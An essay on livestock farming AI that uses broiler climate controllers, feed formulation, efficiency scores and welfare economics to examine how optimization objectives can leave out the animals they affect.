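# Livestock AI as a Case of Optimizing Objectives That Omit Affected Beings

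## Farm AI, its objectives and the animals it affects

Livestock AI is software that uses cameras, sensors and statistical models to monitor farm animals, advise the people who keep them and, in some barns, run the equipment. Most of it serves production rather than the animals. *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World* (Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues, 2020) judged that the products then in commercial use aimed mainly at productive efficiency, whether they tracked feed and fertility or checked for disease.

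Penhros Farm, near Kington in Herefordshire, has four sheds, each with 42,000 broilers (chickens raised for meat). When the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2017) visited, computers controlled the environment, pipes brought in feed and chlorinated water, and the light changed as the birds grew. The farmer had added windows, perches and straw bales, though the Bureau wondered how a chicken at one side of a shed would get past thousands of others to a perch in the middle. About eight batches a year went to the food company Cargill. Farmers are still building on this scale. In *Farm update 333, How a new poultry farm is built*, Ward (2025) toured six new sheds for 40,000 birds each, where computers run the windows, ventilation, weighing and feed bins. The sheds on both farms are larger than usual, since Lilong Chai, of the University of Georgia, says a commercial broiler house usually holds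 20,000 to 30,000 birds.

A shed's ventilation controller compares the measured temperature with a setpoint and starts a fan or a heater when the two differ. Someone chose that setpoint to serve a larger aim. UGA Extension's *Basic Introduction to Broiler Housing Environmental Control*, a guide for American growers, describes the aim of better housing as letting broilers reach their genetic potential by the most economical and efficient methods. *How natural lighting simulator cut broiler unit's feed bill* (James, 2026) reports that a Shropshire farm with four broiler houses installed a new lighting system, improved its feed conversion ratio (kilograms of feed per kilogram of live weight, so lower is better) by 2%, and saved an average of £3,580 a crop. If the whole saving came from feed, the farm was spending roughly £179,000 on feed for every crop. These figures don't measure whether the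 birds preferred the new light.

### The basic terms

An *objective* is the quantity that designers build a system to maximize or minimize. The ventilation controller has a very narrow one, the gap between a reading and a setpoint. Somebody picked that setpoint to serve a larger objective, usually some combination of weight, feed, deaths and cost.

An *optimizer* is whatever searches for actions that improve the objective. A thermostat hardly searches; people did that by trying different setpoints over the years. A learning controller does its own searching, and a breeding programme also searches, over generations of birds.

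The *operator* is the person or company whose goals the system serves. On a broiler farm that may not be the farmer, so whoever chooses the system's targets may spend little time in the shed. The Conversation's *Revealed true cost of Britain's addiction to factory farmed chicken* describes the usual British contract, under which a processing company supplies the feed and collects the birds after six weeks. The farmer never owns the birds but carries the risk if more than the normal 5% die.

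A *constraint* is a limit that the optimizer may not cross, however much the objective would gain, such as a legal cap on the number of birds per square metre. Farmers, like software, can have both objectives and constraints. *A Framework for Transparency in Precision Livestock Farming* (Elliott and Werkheiser, 2023) cites research in which farmers actively maximize a few values and treat others as limits on that effort. An animal's interests could be treated either way. A farmer who treats welfare as a constraint stops improving it once the limit is met, while one who values it for itself has a reason to go further.

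An *affected being* is any being with interests that the system's actions can help or harm. Direct alignment requires only that a controller do what its operator wants, so a controller can be directly aligned without taking any affected being into account.

### Precision livestock farming

The field that builds these systems is called precision livestock farming. Wathes (2007), in *Precision livestock farming for animal health, welfare and production*, defined it as the application of process engineering to farming in order "to monitor, model and manage animal production". His definition has four requirements. Sensors must measure the process continuously. A compact mathematical model must predict how each output responds to changes in the inputs. Each output needs a target, either a fixed value or a path over time. A controller must use the model to adjust the inputs, such as feed or air,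 so that each output follows its target. Advanced machinery, such as a milking robot, does not qualify unless it meets these requirements. The term is now used more loosely for continuous automatic monitoring of animals and barns, whether the results go to a person or a machine.

The definition leaves the target open. Wathes gave a behavioural pattern, a pollutant emission and a growth rate as examples. In practice growth came first, which did not surprise him because managing feed is important and weighing animals by hand is tedious.

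Flockman, which Wathes called the earliest example, measured a flock's feed intake and live weight in real time, compared growth with a target, and adjusted the daily feed supply according to the deviation. Dawn and dusk lighting was timed to match the meals. About 15% of British broilers were once raised under Flockman, though by 2007 Wathes thought the share had fallen far below that. Aerts and colleagues later built a controller whose model re-estimated its own parameters as the birds grew. Berckmans (2026) explains in *Precision livestock farming* that slower early growth reduces lameness by giving the skeleton time to develop before the muscle. The flocks kept to their target curves with a mean error of 3.7 to 6.0%, and mortality was 1.2%, against 3.1% among birds that ate as much as they liked. Wathes and Berckmans report weight, uniformity and mortality for these flocks, but not hunger,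 although a controlled ration could leave birds hungry.

Both of these systems use *closed-loop control*, meaning they act on their own measurements without waiting for a person. The same sensors can instead send an alert to a farmer's phone and let her decide. The difference matters to the animals because a closed loop responds only to what its sensors measure and its objective includes. A farmer who walks into a shed can act on concerns that nobody wrote into the software, and she may help a bird in distress even though it makes no difference to the accounts.

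Farmers can also miss illness in their animals, however. Berckmans recounts a test on a pig farm where microphones monitored coughing but the farmer could not see the alerts. The farmer began to treat the first outbreak only after ten days, treated a second five days after the system had detected it, and never noticed a third. This was a single test, but such lapses are plausible in large sheds.

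### What farms use now

Most AI now used on farms gives advice and supplements the electronic climate controllers that barns have had for decades. Berckmans thinks many of these controllers now do a worse job than they did twenty years ago, because equipment companies have cut the staff who visited farms to help with the settings. He expects the same risk when AI climate controllers arrive.

Cameras are the clearest example of a newer product in daily use. In June 2025, Poultry News reported that Will Raw, a British broiler grower, uses one camera for every 10,000 birds. Each camera takes a picture every ten minutes, and algorithms estimate the birds' weight and check for huddling or heat stress. Raw credits the system with fewer deaths and fewer rejected birds. The Brazilian company Agrisolus sells a comparable service that sends alerts to farmers and technicians. In the Jamaica Gleaner's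 *AI reshaping Brazilian agriculture* (2026), its director said the company looks for the wellness of the poultry, explaining that a bird that feels all right eats well, gains weight and improves the farm's performance.

The largest numbers come from China. According to *China's Biggest Pork Producer Is Putting AI-Powered Robots In Charge*, from Plant Based News, an outlet that opposes animal farming, the pork company Muyuan claims to have more than 3.3 million smart devices, and about 1,200 farms have used another firm's cameras and sensors. Magilan (2026), which makes robots for egg farms, claims that more than 220 are in use. The robots patrol the hen houses and pick out dead, weak and diseased hens. They also identify hens that lay on no more than half of days, so that the farm can remove them.

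Full closed-loop products exist, but people still set their goals. WATTAgNet's *AI could control poultry house variables wirelessly* describes a controller that uses the weather forecast to adjust heating and ventilation in advance, to meet the temperature, humidity and lighting levels the grower has chosen. Systems with more ambitious objectives are still being tested. *Preliminary Evaluation of an Advanced Ventilation-Control Algorithm to Optimise Microclimate* describes a South Korean trial that ran a new algorithm in one house and kept the existing controls in a matching one. *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control of Climate and Energy* (2026) uses a simulated climate and simulated cattle to link barn climate with growth, feed and energy in one control cycle. Its objectives at least include thermal comfort, which a fast loop weighs with safety and energy use when it reviews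 the fans and heaters every five minutes. A slow loop adds daily guidance on growth.

Menendez, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *ASAS-NANP symposium*, interviewed eleven people from the industry and found much the same division. Farms adopted models that assisted experienced managers, while control that acts on predictions was mostly still a goal. Several of the eleven sell such tools, and Berckmans was among them, so their assurances that the technology supports farmers rather than replacing them deserve some caution. Automated sheds are also not typical everywhere. *Technical and economic performance favours fully automated climate control* notes that most Brazilian broilers live in conventional houses with simple fans and natural light.

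### The animals as affected beings

Chickens, pigs and fish count as affected beings if they have interests, and the usual reason for thinking they do is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Researchers cannot observe another creature's feelings directly, so they look for behaviour that a reflex cannot easily explain. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (2000), Danbury and colleagues offered broilers two feeds of different colours, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than birds that walked normally, and the more severe the lameness, the more of their diet the drugged feed made up. In *Pain and pessimism* (2013), Neave and colleagues found that calves were less willing to approach an ambiguous signal after a hot iron had destroyed their horn buds. People in pain similarly expect worse outcomes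 when a situation is uncertain. In *Do fishes have nociceptors?* (2003), Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle reported that trout with acid injected into their lips rubbed their lips on the gravel and took longer to feed again. Sneddon separately found that morphine reduced the rubbing.

Fish remain the most disputed of the three. Some neuroscientists hold that pain requires a cortex like the human one, which fish lack. Birds also lack a layered cortex of that kind, but few researchers now deny on that basis that birds have feelings. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, states that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates, including fish, and many invertebrates. The declaration adds no data, but it holds that ignoring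 a realistic possibility of consciousness is irresponsible in decisions that affect the animal.

Berckmans puts the number of land animals slaughtered each year at more than 70 billion. Annual totals in recent years exceed 80 billion, most of them chickens, according to statistics from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations. The United States alone produces 9.33 billion meat chickens, according to agriculture department figures cited by Chai. Berckmans argues that demand for animal products may grow by up to 65% by 2050, and that using feed more efficiently would meet this demand with fewer additional animals. This argument holds only if cheaper meat does not itself raise demand.

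### Three ways to be left out

An objective can omit an affected being because nobody thought of it, in which case the remedy is to point out the omission. For example, an engineer who tunes a lighting schedule on feed data may never consider how it affects the birds' sleep.

Animal welfare can also be missing from a system's objective because nobody could measure it. Berckmans describes an algorithm that separates the mental part of a pig's heart rate from the parts due to metabolism and movement, but no robust commercial sensor can yet supply it with continuous data on a farm. Without that data, a controller cannot take the pig's mental state into account, even if its designers want it to.

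An operator may also know about an animal's interest and be able to measure it, but choose not to count it because doing so costs money or seems to be someone else's responsibility. More information or a better sensor would not help in that case. The choice can also be partial, as when a company counts animals' comfort only to the extent that it makes them gain weight.

It is hard to believe that farm animals as a whole were left out by oversight, because European law already requires regular inspection of their wellbeing and Ruth Harrison was attacking the automation of their care in the 1960s. The other two reasons are harder to separate. Buller and colleagues combine them when they call better opportunities for natural behaviour "largely incompatible (or unmeasurable)" with many production systems. Slow progress on welfare sensors does not prove indifference, because profitable sensors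 are slow to develop too. A method of measuring how much broilers eat from the sound of their pecking took 17 years to reach a commercial project, although *Sensor-Based Precision Feeding Systems in Animal Production* puts feed at about 65 to 70% of the cost of chicken meat. On the other hand, if Magilan's claims are right, a robot can already find the individual hen that lays too few eggs to pay for her feed. This evidence does not settle which reason applies on farms. One test would be whether anyone at Penhros would connect a cheap and accurate welfare sensor to the shed controls.

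## The measures that farm systems optimize

A welfare sensor wired to the controls at Penhros would change nothing unless the controller's objective also included welfare. Objectives on broiler farms usually combine the birds' weight, the feed they used, their age at slaughter and the share that survived.

### Feed conversion and the efficiency factor

The feed conversion ratio divides feed by live weight, so a bird that has eaten 3.6 kg and weighs 2.4 kg has a ratio of 1.5. Feed is the largest expense in raising broilers, so *Automated Optimization of Broiler Production* (Johansen, 2019) treats the ratio as the industry's main measure of performance. A shed that sends 94 tonnes of live chickens to slaughter saves about 940 kg of feed for every 0.01 drop in the ratio.

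The ratio rises as birds age because heavier birds need more feed to maintain their bodies, so comparing birds of different ages can mislead. Johansen compares an American average of 1.83 with the breeder's figure of 1.53 for Ross 308, a common fast-growing broiler, at 34 days. He calls the comparison naive but still blames the gap on poor management. American birds are usually older and heavier at slaughter, so their size may explain much of the gap.

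Some discomfort raises the ratio. A hot bird pants to cool itself, and panting uses energy that would otherwise go into growth. However, the ratio does not account for time, and it reflects deaths only through the feed the dead birds ate.

The European Production Efficiency Factor, which farmers and breeding companies use to compare flocks, adds both:

efficiency factor = livability (%) × live weight (kg) ÷ (age in days × feed conversion ratio) × 100

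Higher is better. The two flocks below are invented.

| | Fast-growing flock (invented) | Slower-growing flock (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Livability | 96% | 98% |
| Average live weight | 2.45 kg | 2.45 kg |
| Age at slaughter | 35 days | 49 days |
| Feed conversion ratio | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| Efficiency factor | 448 | 265 |

The fast-growing flock scores 96 × 2.45 ÷ (35 × 1.50) × 100 = 448. The slower-growing flock loses half as many birds but scores 41% lower. Even if none of its birds died, it would score only 270.

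The score in this formula depends heavily on time. If the fast-growing flock took one more day to reach the same weight on the same feed, its score would drop by 12 points. To offset this, livability would have to rise from 96% to 98.7%, which means about 1,100 fewer deaths in a shed of 40,000.

Deaths also affect the score less than the formula suggests. Livability multiplied by average weight is the live weight delivered per chick placed, so heavier survivors can make up for dead birds. If the fast-growing flock began with 40,000 chicks, its 38,400 survivors weigh 94,080 kg in total. If another 768 birds had died but the rest had averaged 2.50 kg on the same total amount of feed, the total weight and the score would be the same. Killing a badly lame bird a day or two before slaughter lowers the score, because the bird has already eaten nearly all its feed but its weight no longer counts.

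To see how pain enters, write L for livability, W for weight, A for age, F for the feed conversion ratio and E for the score. For small changes,

change in E ÷ E = change in L ÷ L + change in W ÷ W − change in A ÷ A − change in F ÷ F

Pain can affect the score only through the four terms on the right. If it doesn't kill birds, slow their growth or make them use more feed, every term is zero, and so is pain's coefficient, however bad the pain is. If a fifth of the fast-growing flock spent its last week on sore feet but ate and grew as before, the flock would still score 448. In practice, pain often does reduce growth, and how much of it the score reflects then depends on how chickens respond to it.

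Farmers care about more than the efficiency factor, which is a measure for comparing flocks and works best when they are of the same breed and a similar age. It becomes an objective when someone tunes equipment to raise it or ties a bonus to it.

### Feed recipes and growers' pay

Computers were optimizing chicken feed long before anyone put a neural network in a shed. A feed mill can choose among maize, wheat, soybean meal, oils, minerals and synthetic amino acids, whose prices change all the time, and it wants the cheapest mixture that meets the birds' nutritional requirements. This is a linear programme, a problem in which both the objective and the limits are weighted sums. If x₁ to xₙ are the shares of the ingredients and c₁ to cₙ are their prices, the programme is:

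minimize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

so that, for every nutrient, the amount in the mixture is at least the required minimum, the shares add up to 1 and no share is negative.

A simple invented example has two ingredients and one nutrient, protein. Maize costs £200 a tonne and contains 8% protein, soybean meal costs £400 a tonne and contains 46%, and the feed must contain at least 20%. The cheapest mixture is 68.4% maize and 31.6% soybean meal, at £263 a tonne. It contains exactly 20% protein because any more would raise the cost, and the objective doesn't reward extra protein. The programme also calculates how much a higher minimum would add to the cost, which is £5.26 a tonne for a minimum of 21%. Real recipes have dozens of ingredients and limits, but the solver treats them the same way.

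The nutritional minimums usually come from experiments on growth and feed conversion, so the programme represents the birds' needs as requirements for production. A nutritionist can add other constraints, such as an upper limit on salt, because too much salt makes broilers drink more and the wetter litter that results can burn their feet. The solver will keep salt within that limit, but nothing in the objective favours going below it. The objective also has no term for what the birds would choose. Johansen cites evidence that broilers offered several feedstuffs can put together a diet that matches their needs, which suggests that their choices contain usable information.

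The cheapest feed per tonne isn't always the cheapest per kilogram of chicken, because a poorer feed can worsen the conversion ratio. A company that owns both the mill and the birds can therefore adjust the minimums themselves to maximize its margin on the meat.

In the United States, such companies also pass their objective on to the people in the sheds. As in Britain, the company owns the birds and supplies the feed. The farmer, known as a grower, provides the buildings and the labour and usually pays for fuel and electricity. Many contracts pay growers by comparing them with one another. The company works out what each flock cost it per pound of live chicken, averages this over the growers whose flocks went to slaughter at about the same time, and adjusts each grower's pay:

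pay per pound = base rate + (group's average cost − grower's own cost)

Contracts differ in how much of the gap between a grower's cost and the group average they pass on to the grower. In a hypothetical group with a base rate of 7 cents a pound, an average cost of 45 cents, and a contract that passes on the whole gap, a grower whose birds cost 43 cents a pound gets 9 cents, and one whose birds cost 47 cents gets 5. On a flock of 120,000 pounds, the first grower earns $10,800 and the second earns $6,000.

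Leaving aside medicines and other small items, the grower's cost comes from two sources:

cost per pound = feed price × feed conversion ratio + chick price ÷ (share surviving × average weight)

These are the efficiency factor's variables, except for age. Pain that doesn't change them doesn't affect the grower's pay either, and relieving it can cost her money. If she runs the fans harder on a warm night and the birds are more comfortable but no heavier, she pays for the extra electricity without earning more from the company.

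Comparing growers' costs adds a pressure that a fixed price would not. When other growers find a way to cut costs, the average falls. A grower who declines to copy them because the method is hard on the birds then earns less, even though her own flock has not changed. If everyone cuts costs by a cent, nobody's pay changes and the company keeps the saving. Economists defend these contracts as protection against shared bad luck, such as a heatwave that raises every flock's costs, but the contracts don't protect a grower who happens to receive weak chicks.

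### A temperature controller that learns from each flock

SKOV, a Danish maker of climate equipment for barns, wanted software that would adjust each flock's conditions based on earlier flocks, as an experienced farmer does. SKOV and Aalborg University supported Johansen's doctorate, whose stated aim was to reduce the environmental impact of broiler production and maximize its profit margin. He and his co-workers tried two versions of the software in working barns. *Broiler FCR Optimization Using Norm Optimal Terminal Iterative Learning Control* (Johansen, Riisgaard Jensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the second.

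Flockman, the early British system, rationed feed. Industrial sheds now generally let birds eat as much as they like, so Johansen and colleagues worked with temperature instead. Their controller sets a temperature schedule for a flock's whole life, about 34 days. It also takes in conditions it does not set, such as humidity and carbon dioxide. In the barn version, an automatic procedure kept at most two of these, the most informative about growth.

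Nobody has equations that derive a broiler's growth from first principles, so the researchers trained a small neural network, with seven hidden units, to predict weight and feed consumption from recent conditions and measurements. The simulated version was trained on the ten previous flocks and averaged 20 networks, while the barn version averaged 64. More data would be hard to get, because farmers raise only five to eight flocks a year in each shed, and the breed, feed and building change while the data accumulates.

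Broilers are weighed when they step onto a pad, and from about day 15 the heavier birds do so less often, which biases the weight data. Johansen's thesis explains this partly by citing studies of lameness, which found that fast-growing broilers walk less well as they age and that sick, lame and very heavy birds spend more time lying down. Lameness therefore appears in the controller's data as an error in the weight readings. The researchers corrected the error by relying less on the later readings and more on the weight recorded at slaughter, which improves the estimate but does not help the lame birds.

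The objective is the feed conversion ratio on the last day. Because nobody knows the lowest ratio a shed could achieve, the software sets its target slightly below that of the best recent flock. Each improvement lowers the target again, so by design the controller can never reach it.

After each flock, the software looks for a new schedule that minimizes the sum of two penalties:

(predicted distance from the target)² + (change from the best recent schedule)²

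Each penalty has its own weight. The second penalty keeps the software close to what has already worked, because a network trained on ten flocks can be badly wrong about conditions absent from its training data. If the new schedule produces a worse ratio, the software goes back to the best recent one and tries again with the extra data. Engineers developed this method, called iterative learning control, for machines that repeat one task many times, such as a robot that picks up parts.

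Each schedule's temperature must also stay within a set limit of the best recent schedule's. The limit is 0.5 °C on day 0 and grows steadily to 2 °C by day 35. This restricts the size of each step but sets no minimum temperature. If ten successful flocks in a row each started 0.5 °C cooler than the one before, the day-0 temperature would fall by 5 °C. Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that the limit does not restrict the schedule in the long run. In the earlier trial, a broiler expert and the farmer could still have stopped such a drift, because they had to approve every schedule before the software could use it.

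#### The schedule that won in simulation

Before trying the method in a barn, the researchers tested it on simulated birds, using a growth model based on one broiler expert's experience. A simulated bird matures at full speed at the ideal temperature, which falls gradually from 34 °C on day 0 to 21 °C on day 34. If the shed is too hot or too cold, the bird matures more slowly, but never at less than 85% of full speed.

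The paper compared three aims. Maximizing weight meant keeping the birds at their ideal temperature throughout. Minimizing feed meant holding growth at 85% for the whole period, which gave the worst feed conversion ratio of the three. The best ratio came from holding growth at its minimum for the first 9.5 of the 34 days and then maximizing weight, but it was only about 1.1% better than the ratio from keeping the birds at their ideal temperature throughout.

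In the model, feed consumption depends on how mature a bird is, so a bird eats little during extra days as a small chick. After growing at 85% of its full rate for 9.5 days, a bird is about 1.4 days behind. It never catches up, so it is lighter at slaughter, and lighter birds have lower feed conversion ratios. The farm might therefore get some of the same gain by slaughtering ordinary birds slightly earlier.

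The simulation assumed that cold never slowed the chicks' growth below 85% of full speed, and none of them died however cold the shed became. According to Johansen's thesis, broilers gain the ability to regulate their own temperature only gradually, around day 9, and heat and cold are particularly harmful before then. The simulation's poor conditions fell almost exactly in the days when chicks are least able to cope with them. It had no variable for how the chicks would feel in those conditions, and its objective would not have included one.

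The experiments on real birds that Johansen reviews had mixed results. Cândido and colleagues found in 2016 that mildly cool conditions in the first three weeks gave a feed conversion ratio of 1.20, against 1.27 for the standard temperatures. In another experiment, chicks that started at 28 °C suffered high early mortality. Slightly cool conditions may well be efficient, but chicks could begin to die at temperatures only a little lower.

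#### What happened in the barn

No live flock in these trials followed the simulated schedule. In the summer of 2018, Johansen and colleagues used a much milder schedule from the controller on one flock of about 40,000 Ross 308 birds in northern Denmark. The shed was about 0.5 °C cooler than for the previous flock on days 0 to 4 and 9 to 15, and warmer for a time late in the batch. By the researchers' growth formula, a temperature half a degree from the ideal slows growth by only about 2.5%, and it takes a difference of nearly 2 °C to reduce growth to 86%.

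Even so, the early cooling slowed the birds' growth, and the operator who inspected them reported mild signs of cold stress. The paper reports nothing else about how they fared except their weight and feed. The birds later caught up and finished 200 g heavier than the previous flock after eating only 100 g more. The feed conversion ratio fell by 1.4%, or by 5.9% when adjusted to a standard weight of 2.2 kg.

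One flock is weak evidence that the controller caused the drop. The 1.4% drop amounts to 0.014, which is less than the age-adjusted ratio varied between ordinary flocks in the earlier Danish trial (about 0.017). The weight-adjusted drop is much larger and harder to attribute to chance, but it still comes from comparing two flocks raised in different weather. Johansen and colleagues also say that short tests on biological systems can mislead.

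The earlier trial ran over four flocks in the winter of 2017–18. The researchers discarded two of them because the heating could not cope with unusually cold weather, and in one the temperature fell 5 °C below the schedule on day 10. The first of the other two did slightly worse than the average of ten earlier flocks, and the second did better. Johansen's thesis adds the improvements from the two trials to get 3.8%, and estimates a yearly saving of €8,500 and 26.7 tonnes of feed per shed. Adding the improvements assumes that the gains of two different algorithms would last and would add up, which neither trial tested.

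Johansen writes in his acknowledgements that the thesis is not neutral on animal welfare because of its industrial interests, and he closes them by wishing that all beings everywhere be happy and free. He also argues that the same research could solve welfare problems, and technically he has a good case. The learning method needs only a number at the end of each flock and a set of conditions that influence it. The share of birds walking normally on the last day could serve as that number as well as the feed conversion ratio does. Someone would have to measure that share in every flock and be willing to use more feed if the two aims conflicted.

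### Controllers with a comfort term

Some newer research controllers do give the animals' comfort a term of its own. Sun (2025), in *Intelligent Control and Robotic for Precision Livestock Farming*, a conference talk, presented one from Wageningen University that runs a poultry house's ventilation and cooling. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Sun's slides label the reward "Chicken welfare & Cooling efficiency". The formula is:

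reward = −|indoor temperature − target temperature| − λ₁P − λ₂ε

The welfare term is the distance from a target temperature, and the slides give 16 to 25 °C as the comfortable range. The slides do not define P or ε, though the controller was also meant to save energy. The two λs are weights that set how many degrees of heat the controller will accept to avoid a given amount of P or ε.

Sun's group modelled a barn at Arcen in the Netherlands, using data from the second half of July 2019, when the country had a record heatwave. They compared the learning controller with the barn's existing controls and with running fans and evaporative cooling at full power. Sun reported that the learning controller balanced heat stress and energy use best. It could not prevent heat stress altogether, because that would have needed a bigger ventilation system, and a better objective would not have helped much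 without one.

A second Wageningen project controlled the climate for 88 sows on a farm in Guangdong, in southern China. It penalized the squared difference from a reference temperature, and did the same for humidity and equipment use. Under the plain differences used in the poultry house, four hours at one degree too hot receive the same penalty as one hour at four degrees too hot. Squaring makes the penalty for the single hour four times as large. If harm from heat grows faster than the temperature does, the squared penalty reflects the animals' interests better.

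In both projects, the controller can trade away comfort. Sun notes that reinforcement learning has difficulty with constraints, whereas the method used for the pigs, which relies on a model to predict the effects of its actions, handles them easily. An engineer who wanted a temperature that the controller may never exceed, whatever the energy bill, would have reason to prefer the model-based method.

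The cattle-barn controller of August 2026, in *A Trans-Domain Digital Twin for Bio-Aware Control of Climate and Energy*, has a longer objective. It compares several possible settings of the fans and heaters and picks the one with the lowest cost:

cost = a × discomfort + b × energy + c × safety risk + d × equipment conflict − e × biological benefit

The safety results concern the equipment, for example whether heaters run while the fans are at full power. Biological benefit comes from a daily simulation of the cattle's growth, feed intake, feed efficiency and heat production. Discomfort means a barn temperature outside a preferred range.

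The daily growth simulation can shift the upper and lower limits of the comfort range. It can also change the weight on comfort, for instance by raising it in the phase when the cattle eat most and produce most heat. This weight therefore falls somewhere between instrumental and direct. Comfort has a separate term, and the controller will give up something for it even when growth is unaffected, but growth and feed partly determine what counts as comfortable and how much comfort matters.

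The controller kept its simulated barn within the comfort range without a violation over 1,000 days, but reached only 51% on the paper's own scale for feed use. The comfort result is weaker than it sounds because the model omits several causes of discomfort. It leaves out crowding, sore feet, and ammonia and every other gas that builds up in a barn. It also treats the barn as a single space with one temperature, so it cannot represent a hot corner. The run ended with cattle of 917 kg, heavier than the 746 to 820 kg at which comparable cattle went to slaughter in one study, and these omissions matter more the longer a real animal stays in such a barn.

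All these comfort terms cover only climate, because temperature is cheap to measure and fans can change it. Controlling climate does help the animals. Heat can kill a great many birds in an afternoon, and a controller that starts cooling before growth suffers helps them more than one that waits. But a shed full of lame chickens at the target temperature would get the highest possible welfare score.

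### What researchers aim for and what farms buy

*A Systematic Review of Precision Livestock Farming in the Poultry Sector* (Rowe, Dawkins and Gebhardt-Henrich, 2019) found that research on poultry technology aims at animal health and welfare more often than at production, contrary to what these objectives suggest. Of the 264 papers reviewed, 39.8% had health and welfare as their only goal, and 27.3% had production as their only goal. Counting papers with several goals, 64% aimed at health and welfare and 51% at production.

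The count is weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons. When a paper did not state its goal, one of the three reviewers inferred it. Health and welfare formed a single category, so a system for catching disease early would count even if its developers mainly wanted to avoid losing birds. The reviewers also excluded papers about models and algorithms, where research on controllers like the Danish one tends to appear. They counted mostly sensors and cameras, and a device that measures how birds walk can serve welfare or production, depending on the objective it is used for.

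Few of these devices had reached farms. Only ten of the 264 papers (3.8%) described commercial systems. One of these systems was a camera that tracks how birds spread out and move, which can indicate welfare. The others were mostly sensors for temperature, humidity, dust and gases. Rowe and colleagues point to a similar pattern in dairy farming, where research has been reaching farms for longer. At least 11 motion sensors were on sale to detect when a cow is ready for insemination, but only two sensors were on sale to detect lameness. They quote the explanation that dairy farmers will pay for a straightforward answer to a straightforward question, such as whether to inseminate a cow, when they expect it to make them money.

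This helps reconcile the review with the judgement of Buller and colleagues, a year later, that commercial products were aimed mainly at efficiency. Researchers can choose a welfare goal because a grant pays for the work, while a product has to earn back what the farmer pays for it. Some grants are meant to bring welfare research to market, such as the $4 million that McDonald's and an American research foundation put up for automatic tools to assess broiler welfare.

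The review's search ended in April 2019, and the field has grown a great deal since. Sun's slides give a newer count of 2,338 papers on intelligent control in agriculture or livestock between 2000 and 2025, but the count is not broken down by aim. A more useful figure would be the share of controllers now running in barns whose objectives include any term for the animals beyond temperature, growth and survival. Counting papers by aim would not provide that figure, but manufacturers could, since they know what their own software minimizes.

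## How welfare counts through profit, and what happens to the rest

A system whose objective has no welfare term can still protect animals when poor welfare costs money. Sick animals waste feed, and dead ones bring in no revenue. Welfare then has *instrumental weight*, meaning it counts only because it affects output or cost. Welfare would have *direct weight* if the objective valued it for the animal's own sake, regardless of profit. Critics of intensive farming often underestimate the case for relying on instrumental weight.

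### The energy an animal spends on being unwell

Berckmans gives that case a physical basis. He divides the energy in an animal's feed among everything the animal uses it for:

feed energy = metabolism and immunity + activity + body heat + mental state + product

Animals make meat, milk, eggs, wool or offspring from the feed energy left after its other uses. A cold pig burns feed to stay warm, a sick one uses it to fight infection, and a frustrated one uses it on stress. Since only part of the energy goes into the product, a small saving elsewhere raises output by a larger percentage. Suppose, with invented figures, that 35 of every 100 units of feed energy become meat and that stress takes 2. Removing the stress raises the meat to 37 units, or 5.7% more from the same feed.

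Some of the supporting evidence is good. Measurements in commercial pig houses confirmed that pigs grow less well when the temperature is outside their comfort range. In an experiment, piglets learned before weaning that a certain sound meant a sweet reward. After weaning, playing the sound during fights interrupted about 75% of aggressive acts, although no reward followed. Fewer fights mean fewer injuries and less wasted feed, so both the pigs and the farmer benefit, though the effect may fade once the pigs learn that the sound no longer brings a reward.

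The mental term is the least certain. The output of Berckmans's heart-rate algorithm for pigs correlated with the stress hormone noradrenaline at 0.68, which suggests it tracks stress. But the correlation doesn't show how much feed the stress uses, and profit gives a farmer a reason to relieve stress only in proportion to that amount.

Activity is a more awkward case, because the equation counts it as a loss too, even when it is good for the animals. Berckmans says that walking and play are essential to pigs' health and welfare, and the activity he wants to reduce is fighting. But the equation treats energy spent on play the same as energy spent on fighting, since neither becomes meat. If activity takes 8 of the 100 units and a smaller pen halves it, 4 more units go to meat, twice the gain from removing stress. Anyone who optimized this equation alone would have a reason to keep animals still,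 unless the stillness made them ill or stressed enough to cancel the gain.

### Seven ways for welfare to pay

The zoologist Marian Stamp Dawkins makes a broader economic argument in *Animal welfare and efficient farming* (2016). She defines good welfare as an animal being healthy and having what it wants, and lists seven ways it can pay. Fewer animals die. Healthy animals need less treatment. Their meat and skin are in better condition, so chickens without burned legs or ulcerated feet sell for more. Less stressed animals may resist disease better and need fewer antibiotics. They may also pass fewer infections to people. Farmers like their work more and companies protect their reputations. Finally, some customers will pay extra.

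Several of her examples are convincing because the remedy is cheap. Treating footrot in sheep quickly relieves a painful disease and also improves the ewes' condition, the number of lambs they produce and how well the lambs grow. Straw bedding for dairy cows reduces foot disorders and can pay for itself. Lambs with straw and ramps to climb gained weight faster than lambs without them.

However, the person who pays for better welfare doesn't receive all the benefits. If it prevents an outbreak of flu in people, the public receives most of the gain, which a farm's accounts leave out, along with the animals' comfort. Dawkins says that such benefits to society could have a financial value, though few people have yet given them one. She also doubts that customers will pay for better welfare, since shoppers say in surveys that they would pay much more for eggs from uncaged hens but often buy the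 cheapest eggs.

Most of her firmest financial examples also concern health, the first half of her definition. The second half, what the animal wants, is less closely tied to profit. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee, which advised the British government, found in its *FAWC report on economics and farm animal welfare* that once animals are free of injury, farmers cannot always show that comfort improves production. Giving pigs something to root in may earn almost nothing, although it sometimes prevents an expensive outbreak of tail biting.

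Dawkins argues that conflicts between welfare and profit depend on current breeds, management and technology, and that research should look for ways to remove them. She does not claim that welfare is always profitable. Her programme is reasonable, but it leaves open what a farm should do while a conflict remains. In *Smart farming and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Dawkins (2025) warns that the technology could subordinate animal welfare to the drive for efficiency.

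### Where welfare and output part

In *Animal welfare ethics economics and productivity*, the agricultural economist John McInerney (2002) plots an animal's welfare, as people perceive it, against its productivity. The curve starts with an animal that nobody farms. When people begin to feed it, shelter it, treat its diseases and keep predators away, its welfare and productivity rise together. After a certain point, raising productivity further means confining the animal and straining its body, so its welfare falls. At the far end, the strain is so great that the animal cannot survive, and production collapses.

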